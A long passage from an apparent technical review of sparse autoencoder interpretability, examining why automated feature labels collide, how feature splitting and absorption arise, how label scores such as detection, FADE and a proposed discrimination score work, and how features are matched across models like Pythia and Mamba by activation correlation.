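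But many features do not persist. In GPT-2 small, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer with a correlation of 0.95 or higher, and in later layers this rose to 80 percent. This increase is the opposite of the trend in Gemma, perhaps because a correlation of 0.95 is a stricter test than the one Laptev and colleagues used. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the vanished features were still in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE's dictionary, and found no sign of them.

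Similar directions are not conclusive either. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed MLP features from Pythia-160M and looked for large changes in the residual-stream features of the same layer. They paired each MLP feature with a feature from the previous layer. In 88 percent of the 38,125 cases with a strong effect, both features in the pair had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the feature that changed. Most causal links between layers in that experiment therefore involved features with rather different directions. When features in different layers share a label, one could also be something the model has computed from the other.

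Labels are an unreliable guide to which features persist from layer to layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 by their SAE weights and had a language model compare the published labels of each pair. The language model rated almost none of the label pairs in the earliest layers as having the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after the tenth layer. Yet the paired features in those early layers still tended somewhat to activate together.

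McCann allows that some repetition of labels across layers may be benign, but persistence across layers cannot explain repetition within a single dictionary. The 101 "plural nouns" features occur at 18 sites (a site is one component of one layer). If each site belongs to a single model, and so to a single dictionary, at least one dictionary must contain six or more of these features. The 10 "she" features are all at one site, and so are the 9 "he" features and the 9 labelled "promotes plural verb forms".

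### What a short label leaves out

One label can fit many features partly because features can differ in ways that a three-word label doesn't record. Some of these differences appear in the optional notes that annotators wrote for 70 features in the corpus. Of these notes, 39 contain a qualification such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except".

Many of the notes concern context. Among the "plural nouns" features, one is active in algebra, another in several languages, and another mainly on objects in prepositional phrases. Balcells and colleagues found similar differences between layers. A feature in layer 2 of GPT-2 small is active on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature in layer 4 is specific to evidence in court. In another pair, the earlier feature is active on "special" in several contexts, and the later one on "Special" in the job titles of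 law enforcement officers. A labeller who looked mainly at the highlighted words could give both features in each pair the same label.

Labels also rarely mention how strongly a feature activates on different inputs. Suppose one feature has an activation of 9 on "dogs" and 1 on "committees", and another has the reverse. The label "plural nouns" describes both, but the first contributes mostly on words for animals and the second mostly on words for institutions.

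A label that describes when a feature is active usually omits its effect on the output, and the reverse can also happen. Marks and colleagues, for example, labelled features by either what they are active on or what they cause. Two of their features make the word "to" more likely. One does so after words that can take an infinitive, and the other is active on the objects of verbs and prepositions. The label "promotes 'to'" would fit both. Bricken and colleagues wanted an interpretation to cover both when a feature is active and how it affects later layers, but a three-word label seldom has room for both.

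Exceptions are harder to notice, because the labeller sees where a feature is active but not where it is inactive. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of a tool for checking automated labels. Three interpretability researchers used the tool to examine an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. One of them compared feature 13143, which was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with feature 13256, which was active only on "state". Feature 13143 appeared to cover every word with that prefix except "state".

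Each feature had an accurate description, and the researcher saw the problem only after reading the two sets of examples side by side. Scoring one label at a time tends to miss this kind of failure, and McCann has proposed scores that compare a feature with its neighbours. If another model had a feature for all words starting with "sta", including "state", it would get the same label as feature 13143. The two would count as a match even though feature 13143 does not activate on "state", one of the most common words with that prefix.

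The researcher saw only eight examples of each feature, so the comparison does not prove that feature 13143 is never active on "state". Cases like this also seem rare. Kim and colleagues call them incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line. The three researchers' final counts were 57, 18 and 42 features out of 16,384. Those counts are probably too low. A classifier trained on each researcher's judgements labelled most of the features, and the combined labels identified only 23 to 44 percent of the incoherent splits in a reference set that one of the tool's developers had checked.

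### Feature splitting

More often, the difference between two similar features makes some sense. In feature splitting, a pattern that has one feature in a small dictionary has several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, as with the base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that could both be accurately labeled "starts with L", one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

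To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a letter from one SAE feature, then from two, then three. If an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. The second feature helped a lot for "L" but made little difference for "N". Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, which have fewer features active at a time.

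Features that result from a split can have nearly the same decoder direction and still behave differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two kinds of similarity can vary independently. Two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. Their model of a split is a case of the first kind. One feature in the first dictionary corresponds to several in the second, all with the same direction but each active on a different part of the original feature's inputs. They measure activation similarity on a scale from 0, for features that are never active together, to 1, for features whose activations are always in the same proportion. If a part has a share *p* of the original feature's total squared activation, its similarity to the original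 is

$$\rho = \sqrt{p}$$

When a feature splits into two equal parts, each part has a similarity of about 0.71 to the original. With four equal parts, the similarity falls to 0.5. The similarity between any two parts is 0. The original label is still true of every part, so matching by label ranks them all as equally good counterparts of the original.

Researchers disagree about what a split reveals. A large dictionary may separate patterns that a small one had to combine, or training for sparsity may create narrow combinations of simpler patterns. Chanin and colleagues cite a study that supports the second view for at least one feature. In that study, a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Someone who read the label "Einstein" would be unlikely to think of the first letter.

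### Feature absorption

Absorption also involves a general feature and a specific one, but the specific feature activates in place of the general one on some tokens. Chanin and colleagues found their main example in an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and identifies such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. Feature 1085 is also active on variants such as "SHORT".

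The model still represents the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a token's first letter from the model's activations, and it classified "short" correctly. The probe also gave a direction for "starts with S". Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with it, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085's activation on "short" was about five times as strong as feature 6510's typical activation, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 typically does.

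When the model was asked for the word's first letter, removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect of any feature. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once the "starts with S" component was taken out of its decoder direction. So a feature that a labeller would call "short" also carries the information that the word starts with S.

Training for sparsity causes this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ and "short" as a direction $\mathbf{w}_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activations contain $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$. An SAE with one feature for each direction has to activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. An SAE whose second feature points along $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$ can reconstruct the same vector with that feature alone. If decoder directions have length 1, the feature needs an activation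 of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is smaller, so training favours the second solution.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four known features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When they made one occur only with another, the general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present, and the specific feature's decoder direction became a combination of both. The other two features were unaffected. The same pressure exists wherever one concept implies another. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the examples of "pig", which implies "mammal", and "red", which implies "colour".

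Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They define the absorption rate for a letter as the share of its tokens, among those a probe classifies correctly, on which all of the letter's main features are inactive and one other feature clearly represents the letter instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives average rates of up to about 35 percent, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which a main feature is still weakly active or several other features represent the letter together.

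However, absorption doesn't explain every gap in a feature's activity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in some very sparse ones, the main features for a letter were active on as few as 9 percent of the tokens starting with that letter, and no other feature made up for the rest. Those SAEs had no feature for the letter as a whole, although a labeller who saw only the active tokens could still write "starts with S".

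Small exceptions also have little effect on activation similarity. By the formula for a split, a feature that loses 5 percent of its squared activation to exceptions still has a similarity of 0.97 to a complete version. Two models could each have a "starts with S" feature, one that doesn't fire on "short" and one that doesn't fire on "sun". Their labels would match exactly, and their activations would match closely except on those two words. The difference might come from the SAEs rather than the models, because the amount of absorption depends on the SAEs' width and sparsity.

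## Why label scores miss the problem, and how labels can be made more specific

Researchers usually score each automated label before relying on it. The standard score measures how well the label predicts one feature's activity, so a label can score highly even if it fits many other features equally well.

### How a label is scored

The standard test treats a label as a classifier. A language model, the judge, reads the label and a passage of text and predicts whether the feature is active in the passage. Researchers check the prediction against the feature's actual activation, which they get by running the original model on the passage. They repeat this for passages that activate the feature and passages that don't, and measure how well the judge tells them apart. Paulo and colleagues call this detection scoring. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random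 activating passage above a random non-activating one. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

In a related test, fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. A label that names the right token but omits the context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. In an older test, simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

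A detection score depends heavily on the choice of non-activating passages. Researchers often pick them at random, and random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate a given SAE feature. For example, the feature in GPT-2 small that is active on "evidence" in court cases might be labeled just "the word 'evidence'". If the word occurs in one passage in 500, a set of 50 random passages has only about a one in ten chance of containing it, so the judge usually makes no mistakes and the label scores 1. The same label would also score 1 for the related feature that is active on "evidence" in any context. Neither score would show that the first feature is not active on "evidence" in economics.

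*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) recounts a similar example from OpenAI researchers, in which the label "stop" scores highly for a feature that is really about "don't stop" or "can't stop".

McCann illustrates this with a hypothetical score of 0.95 for a feature labelled "plural nouns". Such a score would mean that the label predicts this feature's activity, but the label might predict the activity of the other 100 features in the corpus that share it just as well. In practice, "plural nouns" might score below 0.95 on detection, because many random passages contain a plural noun and the judge would wrongly expect activity there. A high score is easiest to get when a label names something rare.

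### The invariance proposition

McCann also states the problem formally. Suppose that features *f* and *g* have the same label, $E(f)=E(g)$, and are active on exactly the same texts in a test set *T*. Let *S* be any score that depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature. Then

$$S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T)$$

The proof is that the score has the same inputs in both cases, so it must have the same value. McCann concedes that the proposition is "trivial in form". It follows almost entirely from its premise that the two features are active on exactly the same texts. Such features are close to being an activation match already, so giving them one label does little harm. The proposition doesn't cover the collisions that matter, which are between features whose activity differs.

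The argument therefore relies on an approximate version of the claim. McCann reasons, without having measured it, that features with the same label should have similar scores because they tend to be active on overlapping texts. Otherwise, an expert would have labelled them differently.

Two features may score well on the same label even if they are never active together. When the non-activating passages are random and the label names something rare, any feature whose activating passages all fit the label will score well. For example, if one feature covered "evidence" in court and another covered it everywhere else, both could score 1.

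Harder non-activating passages would help. McCann cites work by Ma and colleagues that penalises overly broad labels by using non-activating passages similar in meaning to the activating ones. McCann proposes testing a label against specific other features.

### Scores that penalise shared labels

The proposed discrimination score measures whether a label helps a judge tell its feature from similar ones. For a feature *f*, the procedure is:

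1. Record which texts in a reference corpus activate each feature in the dictionary.
2. Find the *k* features whose activity overlaps most with that of *f*. The measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one.
3. For each of these neighbours *g*, draw *m* pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates *f* but not *g*, and $t^-$ activates *g* but not *f*.
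4. Give the judge *J* the label of *f* and ask how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
5. Find the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average it over the neighbours.

If $\mathcal{D}(f)$ is the set of neighbours, the score is

$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{D}(f)} \mathbb{E}_{(t^+,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+,E(f)) > J(t^-,E(f))\}\Big]$$

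The term in braces counts 1 when the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the two invented "plural nouns" features from earlier were in the same dictionary. Feature A is active on plural subjects, and feature B on plural nouns in scientific text. The table gives made-up judgements for four pairs of texts, with the first text's probability listed first.

| Activates A only | Activates B only | Label "plural nouns" | Label "plural subjects" |
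|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbours complained | We measured the isotopes | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.95, 0.10 |
| The trains were late | The drug shrank the tumours | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.12 |
| The students cheered | They sequenced the genes | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.96, 0.08 |
| The shops closed | The laser cooled the atoms | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.11 |

With the label "plural nouns", the judge expects activity on every text, and the small differences favour the right one in two pairs out of four. The score is 0.5. With "plural subjects", the judge gets all four right and the score is 1. (Taken literally, the formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that always gave both texts exactly the same probability would produce a score of 0. Counting ties as half would fix this.)

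McCann has not yet run the procedure with a real judge. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it takes 64 judgements per feature. McCann estimates that this is roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score, but that estimate may be too high because a detection score also requires judging many texts.

The choice of neighbours is a bigger difficulty. Features that divide a concept between them have little or no overlap, so choosing neighbours by Jaccard similarity would miss them even if their labels were identical. If every text that activates *f* also activates *g*, there is no $t^+$ to draw. Zhang and Wang found both situations among pairs of features with similar decoder directions: in 21.5 percent of pairs, the features are active at largely separate positions, and in 15.3 percent, one feature's positions lie mostly within the other's. McCann suggests decoder direction or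 text embedding as alternative ways to choose neighbours, and conjectures that the ranking of labels would stay reasonably stable, but has not tested this.

A researcher could use the score to match features across models by taking the neighbours from the second model's dictionary. That requires running both models on the same texts, after which the researcher can compare the activations directly.

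McCann's cheaper alternative, collision-adjusted detection, divides a label's detection score by the number of features $n_a$ that carry it:

$$S_{\mathrm{adj}} = \frac{S_{\mathrm{det}}}{n_a}$$

Dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it needs no further judgements. If 101 features share the label "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would fall to about 0.009. But the adjusted score is hard to interpret, because a perfect label shared by two features gets 0.5, the same as a unique label that is no better than guessing.

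The adjustment also penalises only exact duplicates, so rewording a label avoids the penalty. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that rewording has little effect on scores. They paraphrased labels for about 250 features in each of two models and scored them again. They measured stability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. For detection scores under paraphrasing, this share was 0.82 in Pythia-160M and 0.93 in Apertus-8B. So 101 features could have 101 wordings of "plural nouns", each with nearly its original score and no penalty. Grouping labels by meaning would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how similar two labels must be to count as one.

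The scores were much less stable when van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of activating examples from the same corpus. Stability fell to 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus, and the ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. The labels' similarity stayed high throughout, so it did not reveal the problem. Discarding low-scoring labels before matching two dictionaries could therefore remove a rather arbitrary set of features.

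### FADE's four measures

A single score also can't show how a label fails. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates labels on four measures, each running from 0 to 1. A language model writes some of the test texts and rates the rest.

| Measure | Procedure | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Write new texts from the label and compare the feature's activations on them with those on random natural texts | The label is too imprecise to produce activating texts, or wrong |
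| Responsiveness | Rate natural texts for whether they express the label, then compare activations on those that do and those that don't | Texts that fit the label activate the feature no more than others |
| Purity | Use the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that fit the label | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | Change the feature's activation while the model writes, and rate how often the labelled concept appears | The feature does not steer the output towards the concept |

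Clarity and responsiveness are each measured as $|2p-1|$, where *p* is the probability that a text expressing the label activates the feature more strongly than one that doesn't. The score is 0 if the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate completely. Purity is average precision, where precision is the share of texts above a given activation level that fit the label. The average covers all levels, weighting each by the additional fitting texts it includes.

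For faithfulness, $R_0$ is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength tried:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10 percent of outputs when the feature is off and in at most 28 percent when it is changed, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90, or 0.2.

In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" has the label "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because a language model asked to write about belts mostly writes about the kind people wear. Another feature has a label so broad that responsiveness and purity are low.

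Clarity can detect some overly broad labels that a detection score misses. Suppose again that the label of the court feature is "the word 'evidence'", and that 40 percent of the texts written from it are about court cases. The feature is active on those, but off on the other 60 percent and on nearly all random texts. With ties counted as half, *p* is 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7, so clarity is only 0.4. In general, when several features divide a label's subject between them without overlapping, at most one of them can be active on most of the texts written from the label. But if the features are active on nearly the same texts, the label can have high clarity for all of them, and FADE never compares one feature with another.

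Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features from each dictionary they studied. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, the labels published on Neuronpedia had an average clarity of 0.43. In a dictionary of about 65,000 features, the average was 0.29. Their improved labels scored higher but also fell, from 0.57 to 0.46. They suspect that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to put into words.

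They also examined neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose labels another team had scored by simulation. The 10 percent with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity.

### Why longer labels are not enough

Allowing more words can make labels more specific, but a longer label can also conceal that a feature has several meanings. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If its label lists both, a judge can predict its activity very well. In their view, the usual scores measure whether a feature's meanings can be put into words, not how many there are. Puri and colleagues are more permissive and allow a feature to encode unrelated topics if its label describes them all. For matching, a complete list is better than a label that leaves out Los Angeles, but a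 search could still pair the feature with one in another model that responds only to Socrates.

Zhang and Wang tested whether extra length improves labels. They relabelled 2,240 features from 28 SAEs with instructions to use at most 15, 30 or 60 words. The labels averaged 23, 29 and 35 words, over the first limit and well under the last. A judge then used the labels to rank three texts by how strongly each would activate the feature. Longer labels helped a little. The judge got the exact order right 57.3 percent of the time with the shortest labels and 60.2 percent with the longest, compared with about 17 percent for guessing.

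A ranking test can also detect errors in a label's account of how strongly a feature activates, which a yes-or-no test misses. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang wrote one correct label and one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. Tests that only distinguished active from inactive did so for at most 22.

The same study partly supports matching by label. For 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs, Zhang and Wang compared the similarity of the two labels' embeddings with the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions. Features with more similar directions tended to have more similar labels, with a rank correlation of 0.42 overall and a positive correlation in 130 of the 136 SAEs. Labels therefore carry information about what features add to the activations. But with a correlation of 0.42, many pairs could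 still have similar labels and different directions, or the reverse. Both features in each pair also came from the same model, so their decoder directions were directly comparable.

### Training a labeller to be specific

Researchers can also train a labeller on whether its labels work, rather than only changing their length. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) inserted a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and trained the model to describe it, starting with labels from Neuronpedia as examples. The model then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features, and a second language model wrote four texts from each candidate. The researchers ran these texts through the model under study and recorded the feature's highest activation. Over two rounds, they trained the labeller to prefer the candidate whose texts activated the feature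 most over a plausible one whose texts activated it less.

The resulting labels are often much narrower. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the Neuronpedia label was about coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the feature. The new label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. Another feature's label changed after training from "HTML tags and their attributes" to one that specified the tags for superscript text.

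The SAEExplainer study also tests directly for collisions. It used 2,000 features that the labeller had not seen, from a dictionary of 32,768 for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. From the roughly two million pairs these form, the researchers took the tenth with the least similar decoder directions and counted how many were also in the top tenth for label similarity. If labels were unrelated to directions, about 10 percent would be.

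| Source of labels | Distant pairs with highly similar labels | Average label similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

That is a drop from about 31,800 pairs to about 7,500. The default labels did worse than unrelated labels would have. This seems at odds with the positive correlation that Zhang and Wang found, but their figure covers a wide range of similarities, while this test covers only the least similar pairs. Broad wording may be part of the reason for the poor result. For example, a feature for HTML and CSS and a feature for database code both had default labels beginning "Technical terms related to". A better language model removed much of the problem even without the special training.

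The test's percentages don't measure how many labels mean the same thing, because the top tenth is relative to each method's own labels. The test also covers only features with very different directions, so it can miss collisions caused by feature splitting.

Training for activation can also make labels too narrow. When He and colleagues let the labeller choose from more candidates, texts written from its labels activated the features more reliably, but the labels became worse at describing the features' effects on the output. They attribute this to narrower labels, since the training rewards a label for finding one strong trigger. Narrow labels would reduce false matches between models, but could also cause a real match to be missed if two labellers described the same feature by different triggers.

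Even SAEExplainer's improved labels often fail. In the Llama layer used for the collision test, 58.4 percent of sentences written from these labels activated the feature to at least half its recorded maximum, compared with 33.9 percent for the default labels.

### What a more specific label still cannot show

A label that fits only one feature in its own dictionary may still match the wrong feature in another model. The label "words starting with 'sta'" could be unique in both dictionaries and still leave out an exception like the one a researcher found for "state" with DECODE. A more detailed label helps only if the labeller happens to look for the exception.

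Labels generated from features' decoder directions still need to be checked. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to generate such labels and used a linear map to extend the method to features from other models. In their main setup, the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56.1 percent of a strictly filtered sample of features. They note that agreement does not establish that a label is correct, because Neuronpedia's labels are inferred from activating texts. If both labels omit the same exception, they will still agree.

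A precise description of when a feature is active can also leave out what it has in common with another feature. Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". On a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times, so specific labels would rightly distinguish them. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely after most of the 18 prompts tested. Labels like "the word 'the'" and "possessives" would not reveal this shared effect. Zhang and Wang chose "aim" after some exploration, though, so the result may not hold for other words.

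## Comparing when features activate

Matching features by when they activate does not depend on their labels, so two features labelled "plural nouns" match only if they activate on the same plural nouns. But the result depends on the text the models are run on, how the researcher aligns the two models' tokens, and the rule for pairing features.

### How activation matching works

The procedure has five steps:

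1. Choose a sample of text and run both models on it.
2. Line up the tokens, so that each position in one model's sequence has a counterpart in the other's.
3. At each position, record how active every feature is in both dictionaries. Each feature then has a list of numbers, most of them zero.
4. Compute the correlation between each list from the first model and each list from the second.
5. For each feature in the first model, keep the feature in the second model with the highest correlation.

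The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of two features at position *t*, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages over the whole sample, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

The correlation between two features' activations is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Doubling all of one feature's activations doesn't change the correlation, which is useful because activations are often larger in one model than in another.

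This example reuses the two invented features labeled "plural nouns". Feature A activates on plural subjects in the first model, and feature B activates on plural nouns in scientific text in the second. The second model now also has an invented feature C, labeled "sentence subjects". The table gives made-up activations on six tokens.

| Token | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
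| neighbours (subject) | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| horses (object) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| isotopes (object, scientific) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| enzymes (subject, scientific) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features A and B both have an average activation of 2. In the numerator of the correlation formula, "enzymes" contributes 4 × 4 = 16, "neighbours" and "isotopes" contribute −8 each, and the other three tokens contribute 4 each, for a total of 12. The denominator is 48, so the correlation is 0.25. The same calculation for features A and C gives 0.93. Matching by label would therefore pair feature A with feature B, while matching by activation would pair it with feature C.

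The sample has to include the texts on which similar features differ. In the example, without "neighbours" and "isotopes", features A and B would have identical activations on the remaining four tokens, so their correlation would be 1.

Correlations are especially unreliable for rare features. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active about three times in a sample of 30,000 tokens, and its correlations will depend on those three tokens. If two features are each active only once and happen to share that token, their correlation is 1. If a feature is never active in the sample, its correlation is undefined because the formula's denominator is zero.

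### Lining up the tokens

When two models use the same tokenizer, their token positions already correspond, as with the Pythia and Mamba models that Wang and colleagues compared. For this reason, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares only pairs of models that share a tokenizer.

Features can still be matched when the models use different tokenizers. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier method for two models to any number of models. The procedure goes through all the token sequences in parallel, keeping a window of one or more tokens in each. It repeatedly adds a token to the window with the shortest text until all the windows contain the same text. It then takes each model's activations at the last token of its window and starts new windows at the next token.

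For example, one tokenizer might split "isotopes" into "isot" and "opes", and another into "iso" and "topes". The windows start as "isot" and "iso". The shorter window, "iso", grows to "isotopes". The "isot" window is now shorter, so it grows to "isotopes" too. The method then compares the activations at "opes" in one model with those at "topes" in the other.

The last token is a sensible choice because these language models process text from left to right, so it is the first position where a model has received the whole word. But the procedure discards the activations at "isot" and "iso". A feature that is active only at the beginnings of words could therefore be missing from the comparison whenever the tokenizers split a word differently.

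### Choosing partners

Keeping the best partner for each feature in the first model is one-way matching. It lets several features share a partner, and it can give a different answer in the other direction. Here are some invented correlations between two features in one model and two in another:

| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature A1** | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Feature A2** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

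When we match from the first model to the second, A1 and A2 both pair with B1, and the average correlation is 0.85. When we match from the second to the first, B1 and B2 both pair with A1, and the average is 0.75.

Mutual matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match. It keeps A1 with B1, at 0.9, and drops the other two features. One-to-one matching gives each feature at most one match, and can be done in more than one way. The assignment with the highest total pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.7. A simpler method takes the best pair first, removes both features and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5.

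The same set of correlations can therefore produce averages from 0.5 to 0.9 and a count of either one or two shared features. One-way matching always gives an average at least as high as a one-to-one assignment of the same features, so Ognev and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

The best matching rule depends on the question. For example, one model's dictionary might have a single feature for words starting with "L", while another's has separate features for lowercase and capital "L". One-way matching from the split dictionary pairs both of its features with the general one. That is reasonable for checking whether the model with the general feature represents everything the other model does, but misleading for counting distinct shared features, because it counts the general feature twice.

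### Pythia and Mamba

In an early study, Wang and colleagues compared features between two language models of different designs. Pythia-160M is a transformer, which relies on attention, whereas Mamba-130M keeps a running state that it updates at every token. Both were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. The researchers trained an SAE at each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, ran the models on a million tokens from the web collection OpenWebText, and searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature. With 24,576 features per layer, the search covered about 174 billion pairs.

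The best correlations averaged 0.74. Two easier comparisons serve as baselines for judging whether that is high. The same search gave 0.76 with a second Pythia model, trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

The SAEs seem to account for most of the mismatch. The average for Mamba is 0.26 below a perfect score, but 0.19 of that gap is present even when the language model is the same. Retraining the model adds 0.05, and changing its architecture adds only another 0.02.

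Other work also finds large differences between SAEs for the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained from different seeds on one component of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. SAEs that keep only the few largest activations depended more on the seed than those with a sparsity penalty. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in a later version of their study, where two sets of SAEs on the same model averaged 0.806 with the penalty and 0.726 without it.

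A high average could also come partly from chance, since each Pythia feature has nearly 590,000 possible partners in Mamba and the search keeps the best. The later version tests this with random SAEs that have the same number of features and the same sparsity, which gave an average of no more than about 0.2. Matching individual neurons instead of SAE features gave an average of 0.29. The locations of the matches are further evidence that they are not accidental. Although the search covered every layer, a Pythia feature's best partner was usually at about the same relative depth in Mamba, which is about twice the layer number.

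The averages vary with the text, however. The later version gives results for three collections:

| Text | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama (mixed sources) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |

The average for two sets of SAEs on one model is nearly the same on code and SlimPajama. But the average for Mamba is lower than that by about 0.06 on code and 0.13 on SlimPajama, so the estimated drop from switching models is roughly twice as large on SlimPajama.

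The direction of comparison also matters. Starting from Mamba's features instead of Pythia's raised the SlimPajama average from 0.68 to 0.74, a larger change than switching architectures produced. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of simple features, which tend to have higher correlations. For the two Pythia models, the averages were almost the same in both directions. An average correlation therefore depends on the models, SAEs, text and direction, so comparing averages across studies is risky.

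### Why complex features have lower correlations

In Wang and colleagues' study, the pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a particular prefix. A pair of features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. Pairs of more complex features often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. One pair, at about 0.36, matched a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual works, or parts of them, with a Mamba feature for words related to books, videos and events. Below about 0.2, most features had no discernible pattern.

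To check this trend beyond hand-picked cases, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features based on the ten examples that activated each one most strongly. Simpler features tended to have higher correlations, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models.

Their explanation is that complex features can share a theme but differ in how strongly they activate on each word. Suppose two features for sadness are active only on the words "grief" and "lonely". One has an activation of 8 on "grief" and 2 on "lonely", and the other has the reverse. If the two words are equally common in a long text, the features' correlation is about 0.47, even though they are active on the same words. Features for a single token can differ far less in this way.

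A low correlation is difficult to interpret because it could mean that the second model has no such feature, that its SAE has divided the concept differently, or that both models have a feature for the concept but the two features respond most strongly to different examples of it. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture, because they could not separate real differences from pairs that shared an abstract theme. They warn that other methods for finding differences between models may also confuse the two.

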